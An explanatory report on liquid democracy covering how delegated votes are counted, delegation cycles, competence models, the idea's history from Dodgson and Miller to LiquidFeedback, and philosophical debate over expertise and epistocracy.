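# Liquid democracy: choosing between voting directly and delegating to better-informed voters

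## What is liquid democracy, and how does it differ from direct and representative democracy?

Liquid democracy is a voting rule for groups that take many decisions together. On each decision, every member has one vote and either casts it directly or delegates it to another member, who casts it along with their own. The rule combines elements of direct democracy, in which members vote on every question themselves, and representative democracy, in which they elect others to do it. James Miller proposed such a rule in 1969 and Martin Shubik discussed it in 1970 (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023, *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*). Political parties, companies and online organisations have tried it since. *Liquid Democracy* (Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2025) describes it as meant mostly for low-stakes decisions in mid-sized communities and organisations.

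Much of the research on liquid democracy concerns the claim that it helps groups make more accurate decisions. Some members know more about a given question than others, so if the less informed can delegate their votes to the better informed, the group should get the answer right more often. Whether it does depends on how many votes each member ends up casting, so this report first explains how votes are counted.

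### How the rule counts votes

The political scientists Christian Blum and Christina Zuber gave a four-part definition of liquid democracy, which Paulin (2020) quotes in *Ten Years of Liquid Democracy Research*. Members may vote directly on every issue. They may also delegate their vote on a single issue, a whole policy area or everything, pass on votes they have received together with their own (which makes delegation transitive), and end a delegation at any time.

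In a hypothetical housing co-operative, seven members must decide whether to replace the boiler before winter. Ben and Dee delegate to Ana, who used to install boilers. Cai has never spoken to Ana but trusts Ben, so he delegates to Ben. Eli, Fay and Gus vote directly.

A delegation graph, used to count the votes, has a point for each member and an arrow from each delegator to the person they chose. Nobody has more than one outgoing arrow, so each member has only one path, which normally ends at someone who votes, called a casting voter (or "guru" in some papers). Cai's path runs through Ben to Ana. A casting voter's weight is the number of members whose paths end there, including the casting voter. Ana has weight 4, from herself, Ben, Dee and Cai. Eli, Fay and Gus have weight 1 each. Ben has weight 0 because he has passed on both his own vote and Cai's.

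The group then decides by weighted majority. Each member has a weight *w*, and *v* is 1 if that member votes yes and 0 otherwise. With *n* members, yes wins if the sum of *w* × *v* is greater than *n*/2. Ana votes yes and the other three casting voters vote no, so the sum is 4, which is more than 3.5, and yes wins 4 to 3.

Now suppose Cai reads the engineer's report the night before and decides to vote no in person. His vote no longer goes to Ben and Ana, so Ana's weight falls to 3. The no side wins 4 to 3, with votes from Cai, Eli, Fay and Gus. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a configurable voting platform, gives voters the right to override their delegates in this way, and organisations using the platform cannot switch it off.

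A member in the middle of a chain controls more than one vote. If Ben had voted in person while Cai stayed at home, Ben would have cast two votes. Paulin gives an example with six people, in which one member holds five votes and the sixth member holds one. When a delegator with one follower switches to the sixth member, his vote and his follower's both move, and the group is split three against three.

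### The same seven people under direct voting and under representatives

Each person's opinion on replacing the boiler matters here, because delegation hides it. Ana and Ben are in favour, while Eli, Fay and Gus are against. Cai and Dee lean against, though neither has thought about it much.

If everyone votes directly, "no" wins 5 to 2. With delegation, "yes" wins 4 to 3, only because Cai and Dee's votes went to Ana, who disagreed with them. That might be a defect of the rule or its purpose, depending on whether Ana knows better than they do.

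"Direct democracy" has two meanings in this literature. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean universal voting, in which everyone casts one vote. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a system in which people may also abstain. The distinction changes results, because if Cai and Dee both stayed at home, "no" would win by only 3 to 2.

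Suppose instead that the co-operative uses representative democracy, and last spring it elected Ana, Ben and Gus to a two-year committee. Each committee member has one vote, and yes wins 2 to 1. If Fay had been elected instead of Ben, no would have won 2 to 1. The outcome depends on an election held before anyone knew there would be a vote on the boiler. Cai has a new opinion after reading the report, but he can only lobby the committee.

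| | Liquid democracy | Direct democracy | Representative democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may cast other people's votes | Any member whom someone chooses | Nobody | Elected representatives |
| For how long | Until the delegator changes or ends the delegation | Does not arise | Until the next election |
| On which issues | One issue, one area or all, with different people for each | Does not arise | Everything that comes before the assembly |
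| Can the voter take the vote back? | Yes, at any time before voting closes | The voter never gives it up | Normally only at the next election |
| Votes each participant casts | Their own plus those received | One | One per representative |

As the last row shows, members of a parliament usually have equal votes, while casting voters in a liquid democracy can have very unequal ones. Critics worry about how concentrated those votes may become.

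Instant recall also raises the worry that delegates who can lose their votes at any moment will only relay their voters' wishes instead of using their own judgement. Valsangiacomo (2021), in *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, argues that this need not happen. When anyone can serve as a delegate and voters can choose a different one for each topic, voters have a good chance of finding someone who shares their convictions, and then they have little reason to supervise that person. This argument is about motives, and it depends on voters choosing their delegates well.

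### Variants

Organisations and researchers use the name "liquid democracy" for quite different sets of rules. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026) classified 38 papers on the subject and found that most models appeared in no more than two or three papers. Three design choices matter most for what follows.

One difference is how many times a vote can be passed on. In classical proxy voting, it can be passed on only once. Cai could not then have delegated to Ben, who was not going to vote, and would have had to choose someone who was. Mooers and colleagues use a one-step version in which the system assigns each delegated vote at random to one of the members known to be experts. The case for transitive delegation, as Grossi and Nitsche (2025) put it in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, is that people can delegate to a peer they trust instead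 of to a public figure. The peer need not be an expert, only someone able to find one. The drawback is that voters may know nothing about the person who finally casts their vote.

Schemes also differ in what a delegation can cover. LiquidFeedback, the software that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, lets voters delegate on everything, on a policy area or on a single issue, and the most specific delegation applies. Dee could name Ana for everything, Fay for anything to do with money and Eli for the motion about the bicycle shed, and these delegations would stand until she changed them. Other schemes let a voter split one vote among several delegates.

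The most consequential design choice is whether a member can both delegate and vote. In many academic models, each member does one or the other. In LiquidFeedback, a delegation is a standing instruction that applies only if the member does not act. When Cai votes on the boiler, the software suspends his delegation to Ben for that vote and leaves it in force for the next one. If he loses confidence in Ben, he can recall the delegation in a separate step. The software's developers insist on the difference. Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2022), in *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, point out that members can vote or not vote whether or not they have a delegation, and that only one of the four combinations, a delegation and no vote, gives the decision to someone else. A member with neither a delegation nor a vote abstains.

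Under standing delegations, the graph alone therefore doesn't determine the final weights. Ana may be on holiday, and if neither she nor anyone behind her votes, four votes go unused and "no" wins 3 to 0. Ben or Dee may also vote directly, which reduces her weight. Grossi and Nitsche calculate how many votes a member can expect to cast, assuming for simplicity that each person votes with probability one half, independently of the others. A vote that starts *d* steps away reaches the member only if its owner and everyone in between fail to vote, which has probability (1/2)^*d*. Ben and Dee are one step from Ana and Cai is two steps away, so when Ana votes she can expect to cast 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 votes, not 4. For a member at the end of a single chain, the expected number never exceeds 2, however long the chain is. The figure of one half is arbitrary, and in a group where hardly anyone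 votes directly, the expected number approaches the full weight.

### When delegations form a circle

Some months later the co-operative votes on an insurance contract. Ana feels she doesn't know enough to decide, so she delegates to Cai. Cai still delegates to Ben, and Ben to Ana, so the three form a delegation cycle. Dee's vote also enters the cycle because Dee delegates to Ana. As a result, nobody casts four of the seven votes.

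Researchers have counted such votes in several ways, and the counting method can determine the outcome. Suppose signing is the correct decision and Eli, Fay and Gus all vote yes.

The simplest option is to treat the four votes as abstentions, in which case Yes wins 3 to 0. LiquidFeedback ignores unresolved cycles in this way. Christoff and Grossi (2017) studied circular delegations within a theory of yes-or-no voting that allows abstentions.

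Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, instead give a member caught in a cycle the accuracy of a coin toss. They reason that such a member has taken part without indicating which option they favour. If the four votes were independent fair coin tosses, yes would need at least one of them for a majority of the seven, and would get it with probability 15/16.

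Halpern and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case and count all four votes as wrong. Yes then has 3 of the 7 votes, so the group makes the wrong decision. Under this assumption, cycles can only hurt liquid democracy, so any favourable result the researchers prove holds despite cycles.

A fourth approach is to ask voters for a backup. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) lets each voter list several delegates in order of preference, so that the system can try the next name if delegating to the first does not lead to a cast vote. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) adds a fallback ballot, the voter's own choice, used only if every listed delegate fails. The combined scheme also keeps delegations secret while they form. In simulations where the most popular delegates drop out, it cuts the share of lost votes from 26% to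 3%.

Ranked lists also have a drawback. *Circular Delegations* (Behrens, 2015) reports that any system of ranked delegation that respects voters' chosen delegates, at least in trivial cases, must either treat delegating and direct voters unequally or allow negative voting weight, meaning that a vote can count against the option it supports. Behrens is one of LiquidFeedback's developers and has a stake in its simpler design, but the dilemma applies to ranked systems whatever rule they use to break cycles.

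For that simpler design, Behrens calls cycles "a nonexistent problem". With standing delegations, if any member of the circle votes, that member's own delegation no longer applies and the circle becomes a chain. If only Cai votes on the insurance contract, he casts four votes: Ana's, Ben's, Dee's and his own. If only Ana votes, she casts the four. If both vote, Ana casts three and Cai one. Votes go unused only when Ana, Ben and Cai all fail to vote. Dee then has nobody representing her, as would happen in an ordinary chain whose last member didn't vote. The circle protects her better than a delegation to Ana alone, because any of three people can cast her vote instead of just one. Behrens and colleagues report that some active users build cycles on purpose for this reason.

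### Why rational voters would form cycles

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) turns that observation into a game-theoretic argument. In its model, each voter has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which can represent a political spectrum, and a fixed probability of voting in each election. Each voter names at most one standing delegate. A voter's payoff from an election is their personal tolerance minus their distance from whoever casts their vote, or zero if nobody casts it. Voters therefore want someone close to them to vote on their behalf, and would rather their vote go uncast than have it cast by someone farther away than their tolerance.

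Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two voters. Each votes half the time, they stand 0.1 apart, and each has a tolerance of 0.25. If Ana names nobody, she gets 0.25 when she votes and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.125. If she names Ben, she also gains 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 in the quarter of cases when he votes and she doesn't, raising her average to 0.1625. Naming Ben never makes her worse off, because the delegation has no effect when she votes. Ben has the same reason to name Ana, so they form a cycle of two.

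The general proof uses the same step. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per voter, where no voter would gain by changing only their own. Suppose a chain in equilibrium ended with a voter who had named no delegate. The person delegating to this last voter must find them acceptable, or would do better without a delegate. If acceptance is always mutual, the last voter would gain by delegating back, which contradicts equilibrium. So no chain can end that way, and every connected group of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle.

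The proof requires that acceptance be mutual and that nobody be certain to vote or certain to stay at home. If Ana accepts Ben but he does not accept her, she delegates to him, he delegates to nobody, and no cycle forms. Some groups have no equilibrium. Brill and colleagues construct examples with as few as three voters, but these look rare. When simulated voters revised their delegations one at a time, they reached an equilibrium in all 20,000 cases. In a separate set of random groups, nearly every connected cluster of voters contained a cycle, even where acceptance was not mutual. Average payoffs in equilibrium were about 98% or more of a theoretical upper bound, compared with roughly half when nobody delegated.

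This explains well why cycles appear on platforms with standing delegations, and it is a good reason not to treat them as user error. It doesn't show whether the group decides correctly, because the voters in the model want a delegate who thinks as they do, and the model doesn't treat any view as right or wrong.

### A correct outcome, and competence

The claim about accuracy needs a different model, in which one outcome is correct regardless of how anyone votes. For example, replacing the boiler now is correct if it would otherwise fail this winter, and keeping it is correct if it would last until spring. The model doesn't apply to the many political questions that have no correct answer independent of the vote.

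Suppose also that the seven members have a common interest, meaning that they all want to replace the boiler if and only if it is about to fail, and differ only in what they know. They would no longer have a common interest if Gus were moving out in January and opposed any spending, whatever the state of the boiler. He would then be a partisan, a voter who wants one option to win whether or not it is correct. Dhillon and colleagues allow for partisans, and so for the risk of delegating to one by mistake.

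A voter's competence is the probability that they pick the correct option using their own judgement. Economists call this the precision of the voter's signal. A competence of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Suppose Ana's competence is 0.8 and everyone else's is 0.6, so Ana is the expert.

In the version that Halpern and colleagues use, each casting voter is right or wrong at random according to their competence, independently of the others, and the weighted majority decides. They define the gain from delegation as the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right under universal voting. Independence is a strong assumption. If all seven members had read the same salesman's brochure, they would tend to make the same errors, and extra voters would add little.

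Models also differ in what voters know about one another. Mooers and colleagues assume that everyone knows who the experts are and how competent they are, and that ordinary voters otherwise know only their own competence. Halpern and colleagues assume only that competence affects, on average, who delegates or to whom, without requiring voters to know anyone's competence. Bloembergen and colleagues let the better option differ from one voter to the next, so even a highly competent delegate may be the wrong choice.

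In the original vote on the boiler, Ana casts four of the seven votes. That is a majority, so the co-operative is right exactly when she is, which is eight times in ten. What the other six members know about the boiler does not affect the result.

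## Who first proposed it, and what problem were they trying to solve?

James Miller's 1969 proposal contains most of the modern rule. Miller mainly wanted citizens to be able to decide on laws without depending on politicians, and was less concerned with whether a group makes the correct decision. The argument that delegation lets better-informed voters decide came later, largely through papers posted online.

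### Miller's home console

Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, lists well-known works from 1957 to 1962 in which Anthony Downs, Duncan Black, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock dismissed large-scale direct democracy as impractical. By the end of the 1960s, some economists thought computers would soon make it practical, including Miller (1969) in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*. Miller was an assistant professor at Georgia State College, and both Buchanan and Tullock had commented on an earlier version of the article.

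*The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (Behrens, 2017) quotes Miller's description of the scheme at length. Miller reported predictions that within 20 or 30 years every home would have a console linked to a computer, which children would use for homework and parents for writing grocery lists and paying bills. The console could also record a vote on every issue before the legislature.

Citizens could vote on everything themselves, give someone else their proxy for everything, or do some of each. Miller expected most people to vote in person on major issues and give someone their proxy for minor ones. They could give it to anyone for as long as they liked, much as shareholders do in large corporations. Representatives would have no term of office, because a representative would be anyone who currently held other people's proxies. Someone who lost them all would stop being a representative, which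 could happen from one day, or even one hour, to the next.

Miller had two complaints about existing legislatures. First, people across the political spectrum distrusted the intermediaries between them and the law. The New Left objected to the "establishment" and conservatives to the "liberal clique", and Miller thought direct participation would largely solve both problems by bypassing the intermediaries. Second, a representative who needs the votes of one district has to conform to the wishes of supporters there, whatever people elsewhere think.

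Miller used the second complaint to answer the worry that instant recall would stop representatives from using their own judgement. Miller thought recall would probably make them freer. Suppose a representative with 5,000 proxies changes her mind about farm subsidies, and 4,000 of her supporters leave. A district representative who lost that share of her voters would probably lose her seat at the next election. Under Miller's scheme, she can look for new supporters anywhere in the country, and if 3,500 people who share her new opinion give her their proxies, she continues with 4,500.

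This works for a representative whose new opinion is already popular with some voters. It helps much less if she has studied the evidence and reached a conclusion that hardly anyone shares yet, because she might have almost no votes left by the evening. As in Valsangiacomo's more recent defence of instant recall, people delegate to someone they agree with, who may or may not know more than they do.

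Miller also considered impersonation, and suggested that a special metal key, a coded combination or a thumbprint would stop anyone except the owner from using the console. Behrens, who has built voting software, replies that such measures can identify the voter but don't solve the harder problem of letting voters check what the machine does with a secret vote.

### Shubik's worry about speed

The economist Martin Shubik replied the following year in a six-page article, *On homo politicus and the instant referendum* (1970). Shubik accepted Miller's forecast about technology and expected large numbers of people to take part in policy-making by computer within ten to twenty years. He hoped this would strengthen democratic institutions, but added that "it is by no means evident that this will be the result" (quoted in Campbell, Casella and colleagues, *Delegation under Liquid Democracy*, 2022).

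Shubik uses "Homo politicus" for a kind of voter who, as Dhillon and colleagues explain it, is well informed about politics without being directly involved in it. In Green-Armytage's summary of the article, such people stand between the political elite and the many voters who spend little time thinking about how they will vote. They matter because they influence the less attentive voters. An example might be someone who has read about a bill and whose colleagues all ask them about it.

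That influence takes time, and Shubik feared that in an instant referendum, the less attentive voters would decide before hearing from the people around them who had thought about the question. He therefore suggested holding every referendum twice, with at least six weeks between the two votes.

Miller's proxies partly address this. If busy voters give their proxies to a colleague who reads about politics, the colleague doesn't need six weeks to persuade them. But Miller expected people to vote in person on major issues, where a hasty decision would do the most damage. Shubik's remedy of holding two polls would slow down the vote itself, but hour-to-hour recall would still let many proxies change hands just before the second poll closed.

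Of the two, only Shubik worried about what voters know, and he saw it as a reason for delay rather than delegation.

Zacks and Harris (1971) were more enthusiastic about speed. In *The Instant Referendum*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, they proposed that residents take part in city council proceedings through two-way cable television. They blamed unresponsive local government for the failure to solve the problems of urban minorities, and they thought remote voting was already technically feasible.

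In 1972 the economists Dennis Mueller, Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett used the exchange between Miller and Shubik to introduce a different idea, which was to choose the national legislature at random from among the voters. Willett had also commented on Miller's draft. In the extract in Equality by Lot's *Mueller, Tollison and Willett advocating sortition in 1972* (2023), the three argue that legislators chosen by lot would have no district to buy off with local spending, that minorities would have seats in proportion to their numbers, and that uninformed voting would no longer be a problem.

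Green-Armytage agrees with them that citizens cannot all become fully informed on every issue, but thinks they overlooked how Miller's proxies could let a few people study each question on behalf of the rest. A lottery also gives a capable legislator no better chance of being chosen than anyone else. On average, a randomly chosen legislature is as well informed as the public, while voters who choose their own proxies can do better if they can tell who is well informed.

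### Earlier schemes for carrying other people's votes

Weighted representatives and transferable votes are both older than Miller's article. Charles Dodgson, the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a kind of vote transfer in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). He was concerned with elections in which a district returns several members, where some votes are wasted because popular candidates receive more than they need and others receive too few to win. Under an existing remedy, the single transferable vote, voters rank the candidates so that officials can move surplus votes to a later choice. Dodgson thought an "ignorant Elector" could name a favourite but would not know how to rank five or six candidates.

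Dodgson's solution was to make each vote the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer to another candidate or leave unused. He replied to those alarmed by this that a voter who trusts a man enough to send him to Parliament can surely trust him with a spare vote. Behrens remarks that the same reasoning would support transitive delegation.

Dodgson's scheme is far from liquid democracy. In the housing co-operative, Cai would have voted for Ben as a committee member, and Ben could have used Cai's vote to help elect Ana. Cai could not have taken his vote back, and he would never have voted on the boiler.

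William U'Ren, a reformer in Oregon, put forward a "Proxy Plan" in 1912 that would have replaced the state's two legislative chambers with a single assembly of sixty members. Each member would have served a four-year term and cast as many votes as he had received at the last election. People could have voted for a candidate anywhere in the state, which would have helped parties whose supporters were thinly spread. If a Socialist lost, the party's candidate for governor would have cast the loser's votes in the assembly. Passing a law would have taken a majority of all the votes cast at the preceding election. Oregon's voters rejected the plan by 71,183 to 31,020. Like liquid democracy, it would have given members unequal weights, but those weights would have stayed fixed until the next election, and citizens could not have voted directly on a bill before the assembly.

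In the last chapter of *Toward a Mathematics of Politics* (1967), Tullock proposed that every voter choose a representative, who would have as many votes as supporters. Voters could also choose themselves, watch the proceedings on a broadcast and vote "by wire". Representatives with more votes would get more pay and speaking time. Tullock supposed that nobody had proposed such a system before because it would have been unworkable without computers, although U'Ren had put the weighting of representatives' votes on the ballot 55 years earlier.

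Behrens points out that Tullock's scheme lacks two features of the modern rule. Voters could not name different people for different subjects, and they could not take their vote back immediately. Somebody who chose to be represented therefore could not step in to vote on an issue they cared about, whereas Miller's scheme let them vote on that issue and leave the others to their proxy.

| | Can citizens vote on bills themselves? | Can they take their vote back before the next election? | Can the person who receives a vote pass it on? | Main problem to solve |
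|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson, 1884 | No | No | Yes, from one candidate to another | Wasted votes |
| U'Ren, 1912 | Not in the assembly | No | Only automatically, when a candidate loses | Unequal representation of parties and voters |
| Tullock, 1967 | Yes, by choosing themselves as representative | No | No | A legislature that does not mirror the voters |
| Miller, 1969 | Yes, on any issue | Yes, at any time | Miller does not mention it | Dependence on politicians |

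Researchers disagree about whom to credit. Dhillon and colleagues write that Miller first suggested liquid democracy, while Mooers and colleagues trace it to both Dodgson and Miller, even though Dilip Ravindran is an author of both papers. The case for Dodgson is that his proposal let whoever receives a vote pass it to someone else. The case for Miller is that his let citizens choose on each issue whether to vote or delegate, and change that choice at any time.

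Aguirre Sala (2022), in *The Liquid Proposal Facing Democratic Challenges*, makes a stronger claim for Dodgson, describing his proxies as transitive and open to recall. The passages that Behrens quotes don't support this. Dodgson makes a vote the absolute property of the person who receives it, so the voter cannot recall it, and Behrens finds no mention in Dodgson of a vote moving more than one step. Miller has the better claim to the rule as a whole, since deciding issues directly and taking votes back are central to it and Dodgson's scheme allows neither. Dodgson does deserve credit for seeing that the recipient of a vote might do something with it other than cast it.

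### Where the name came from

Aguirre Sala traces the name "liquid democracy" to a blog from the middle of 2000 that has since disappeared. He connects "liquid" with voters' ability to change direction as a debate goes on. Several people later claimed to have invented liquid democracy, but Behrens could not confirm their claims.

The name "liquid democracy" became popular in Germany through the Pirate Party movement, where Behrens and his three colleagues came across it in 2009. They found the concept still vague. According to their *Editorial* in The Liquid Democracy Journal (2014), the German government was then planning a system of internet censorship, and people who had grown up with the internet wanted new ways to organise politically. The four developed LiquidFeedback to overcome the limitations they saw in political parties.

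They had not heard of some earlier proposals. Behrens says that when they created the software, they did not know of Green-Armytage's website, which already described several of its main elements. Because people have sometimes reinvented liquid democracy, a resemblance between two schemes is weak evidence that one led to the other.

In The Liquid Democracy Journal (2014), the four editors included transitive delegation in their definition of liquid democracy, adding the one major feature that Miller had left out.

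### Transitive delegation and the search for specialists

Around 1995, Rob Lanphier proposed "Public Ballot Stewardship" online. People could appoint a "steward" to vote for them, replace the steward at any time and overrule the steward on a particular decision. They could also have separate stewards for subjects such as defence and education. Lanphier came close to transitive delegation by imagining a single steward whose trusted advisers would choose the vote in their own specialities, but never said that stewards could pass votes on.

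Lanphier limited stewards to more routine matters, such as budgets and minor bills. Everyone would be able to see how everyone else voted on these matters. Constitutional amendments and presidential elections would keep the secret ballot, with one vote per person and no stewards.

Bryan Ford's paper "Delegative Democracy", dated 15 May 2002, made transitivity explicit, and Behrens thinks Ford may have been the first to do so. Ford wanted it to allow specialisation. In Green-Armytage's account, Ford's delegates work through committees, and a delegate who does not want to take part in one can pass the votes they hold to a trusted person who does. A voter who chose a generalist would then have a specialist voting in each committee without having to find them all.

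Ford wanted individuals' votes to be private and delegates to be accountable. Behrens regards private voting as a step backwards from Lanphier, because voters cannot verify a secret electronic count. LiquidFeedback has no secret ballot. Ford's paper did not settle how to run the system, and its implementation section read only "Under Construction". In the later *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), Ford presents liquid democracy as a product of networked computing, which may cut the cost of interactions between people and governments by many orders of magnitude. Miller had made much the same point about the home console.

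The clearest early argument for delegating to better-informed voters came from James Green-Armytage, who posted his proposal, *Direct Democracy by Delegable Proxy*, to an online discussion group about election methods. In the accompanying message, he dates his first version of many of the ideas to October 2003. Voters could name a different proxy for each issue, and votes could pass along a chain of proxies of any length. Unlike Miller, he preferred polling stations to voting from home, because the internet was insecure and not everyone had equal access to it.

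Green-Armytage wanted people to be able to delegate to somebody who knew the subject, such as an ecologist on a question of ecology. He also considered a trade bill with several versions. Most voters don't know anyone who has read them all, but their proxies, or their proxies' proxies, might. Grossi and Nitsche made much the same case for transitive delegation two decades later.

In the 2014 paper, Green-Armytage says that voters have values of their own but may not know which vote would serve those values, so they do best to find a delegate who shares their values and understands the issue better. Two people with opposite values could each choose an excellent delegate this way and end up on opposite sides. Delegation can lead the whole group to a correct outcome only if its members also have a common interest.

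## Why might it be right to hand votes to better-informed voters?

In *Liquid Democracy: Potentials, Problems, and Perspectives*, Blum and Zuber (2016) argued that liquid democracy uses more political expertise than purely representative democracy and is more equal. Political philosophers had paid it little attention before then.

Their argument from knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions have a correct outcome, however people vote.
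2. Some people know more than others about what that outcome is, and they are different people on different issues.
3. Voters can usually tell who knows more about an issue than they do.
4. Voters who may choose a different delegate for each policy area will tend to choose those people.
5. Therefore, a liquid democracy will reach the correct outcome more often than a purely representative one.

Representative democracy handles specialised knowledge badly because each voter has to choose one person or party for everything. *Liquid Representation* (Voorbergen, 2024) describes a voter who agrees with one party about climate and another about immigration, and must compromise on one issue whichever they choose. Likewise, a politician who has spent twenty years on pensions may know nothing about fisheries. If voters can choose a different delegate for each area, specialists can vote on policy themselves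 instead of advising politicians who may ignore them.

When Dee delegates to Ana in a group that already votes directly, Ana's better-informed judgement replaces Dee's, but the group loses an independent judgement. The gain does not always make up for that loss.

The argument from equality needs no correct outcome:

1. Citizens should have equal power over the laws they live under.
2. In a representative democracy, only the elected representatives can vote on most laws.
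3. In a liquid democracy, any citizen can vote on any law or receive other people's votes, and nobody keeps those votes for longer than their owners wish.
4. Therefore, a liquid democracy shares out power more equally than a representative one.

This is equality of opportunity. Ana still casts four votes and Eli one, but Eli was always free to vote on the boiler himself and to ask Dee for her vote. Voorbergen points out that running for office takes money and years of work inside a party, and that parliaments represent poor and less educated people less well than others. Liquid democracy removes the need to win an election, though people with money and a large following would presumably still collect votes more easily.

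The two arguments conflict. Delegation improves decisions by moving votes to the few people who understand an issue, but the more votes they collect, the less equal the group becomes. If only equality mattered, universal voting would seem better. Green-Armytage argues that direct voting is less equal than it looks, because people with long working hours or little education may be unable to cast a vote that reflects their values. Delegation lets them keep their influence. Blum and Zuber list unequal voting power as one of two problems with the basic model. They suggest that delegates should act as trustees and follow norms of good deliberation. This would restrain how Ana uses her four votes but wouldn't reduce their number.

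### What could make a political decision correct?

In the simplest case, a decision depends on a fact, such as whether the co-operative's boiler has a cracked heat exchanger. An engineer can open the boiler and look. Ana is more likely than Dee to guess right beforehand, and by spring everyone will know the answer. But groups usually vote on what to do rather than on facts, and knowing whether the exchanger is cracked settles what to do only if the members have a common interest.

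A decision can also be correct because it is the best way to reach a goal that everyone shares. Suppose all seven members want to heat the building for ten years at the lowest total cost. Replacement is then correct if it would cost less than repairs, including fuel. This is harder to check afterwards, because nobody sees what the other choice would have cost, but an engineer and an accountant would still judge it better than someone who was guessing.

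Outside small groups, shared goals are often vague. Green-Armytage gives the example of a tax reform that could make incomes more equal but reduce total income, or the reverse. A voter may know what balance she wants without knowing which tax rates would produce it. An expert can help her find those rates, but the same rates would not be right for someone who wants a different balance. Similarly, economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the best carbon tax also depends on how much weight to give people who are not yet born.

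In the broadest sense, a decision is correct if it is just or serves the common good, even if members disagree about what justice or the common good requires. The co-operative might have to decide, for example, whether to divide the cost of the boiler equally or by the size of each flat. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defends the view that such questions have true answers, using "true" in a minimal sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that some laws are unjust already accepts truths of this sort.

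In Estlund's sense, there is a correct answer to whether the law should allow same-sex marriage, but it is much less clear who the experts are. Green-Armytage calls the question entirely non-technical and sees little need for a delegate's expertise. A voter may consider somebody especially wise about it only because the two of them agree. A broad meaning of "correct" therefore gives more decisions a correct outcome, but it weakens the premise that voters can tell who knows more. The argument from knowledge is strongest for questions of fact and for means to an end that the group really shares, which are only part of politics.

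### Giving experts extra votes by law

If some people know better, a group could give them more votes. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving more votes to people with more education. His plan is a mild version of what Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls "epistocracy", a regime in which those who know best rule.

Suppose the co-operative's rules gave any heating engineer five votes on heating. Ana and Ben would win 6 to 5 against the other five members. The co-operative would replace the boiler, as it did under delegation, but Cai and Dee would have lost to votes they had no part in giving to Ana. Cai could not have reduced her total after reading the engineer's report. The rules would also have to define an engineer, and Ana, who used to install boilers, might not qualify.

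The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: political questions have true answers, some citizens know more of them than others, and this greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority over the rest. Many democrats reject one of the first two claims, replying that political answers are only personal preferences or that everybody knows about equally much, as *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) recounts. Supporters of liquid democracy who rely on the argument from knowledge cannot use either reply, because their argument requires both true answers and unequal knowledge.

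Estlund accepts both claims but denies that authority follows from them. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about surgery than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to a government, so rule by experts would need some other basis.

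Estlund thinks the basis for a claim to rule has to be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, including reasonable people who are mistaken. The objections of someone who believes that their own race should rule don't count. But suppose one religion is true and its priests know what God wants the law to be. A reasonable but mistaken atheist still doesn't recognise the priests as experts, and Estlund thinks this blocks the priests' claim to rule.

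Estlund had used the same reasoning in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) against the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economic experts to have more power. Estlund points out that educated people have differed from others in race, class, gender and religion, and that such differences can narrow their moral vision. Caplan had controlled for those factors statistically, but Estlund replies that a reasonable person could still suspect a further bias that nobody has thought to measure.

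Caplan was not persuaded, and writes in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a different argument, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that even if knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, ignorance can be a reason to deny someone power over others. He concludes that keeping uninformed and irrational people from voting would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. Liquid democracy would not satisfy him, since it only lets such people delegate their votes.

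Estlund replies to Caplan that majority rule also needs a justification, and that greater numbers alone don't supply one. If fairness were the only point of voting, a coin flip would do as well, because everyone would be equally unable to change the outcome. People expect voting to produce at least somewhat better decisions than a coin flip. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict is binding even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the right answer. He wants the most accurate procedure that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, even if a more accurate one exists.

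### Does voluntary delegation escape Estlund's objection?

For the most part it does, because nobody has to declare Ana an expert. Dee may think Ana understands boilers and Eli may think she is a fool, but both can accept a rule that gives each member one vote to use or pass on. Green-Armytage describes delegation as a transfer of information, in which Dee copies Ana's choice onto her own ballot. If Ben, Cai and Dee had called Ana the evening before and voted as she advised, "yes" would have won by the same 4 to 3, and Eli would have had no special complaint.

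Voorbergen accepts this description for small groups, where everyone can take part in the discussion, and treats liquid democracy there as direct democracy in which some people copy others' votes. In a large society, the people who cast votes become something like a parliament. Voorbergen thinks their decisions are then legitimate only if these voters properly represent everyone else and can deliberate with one another.

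Delegation still differs from a patient's consent to surgery, because the patient gives the surgeon power over the patient's own body, while Dee gives Ana a share of the power over Eli, Fay and Gus. Dee's consent explains why Ana may cast Dee's vote, but not why Eli should help pay for the boiler.

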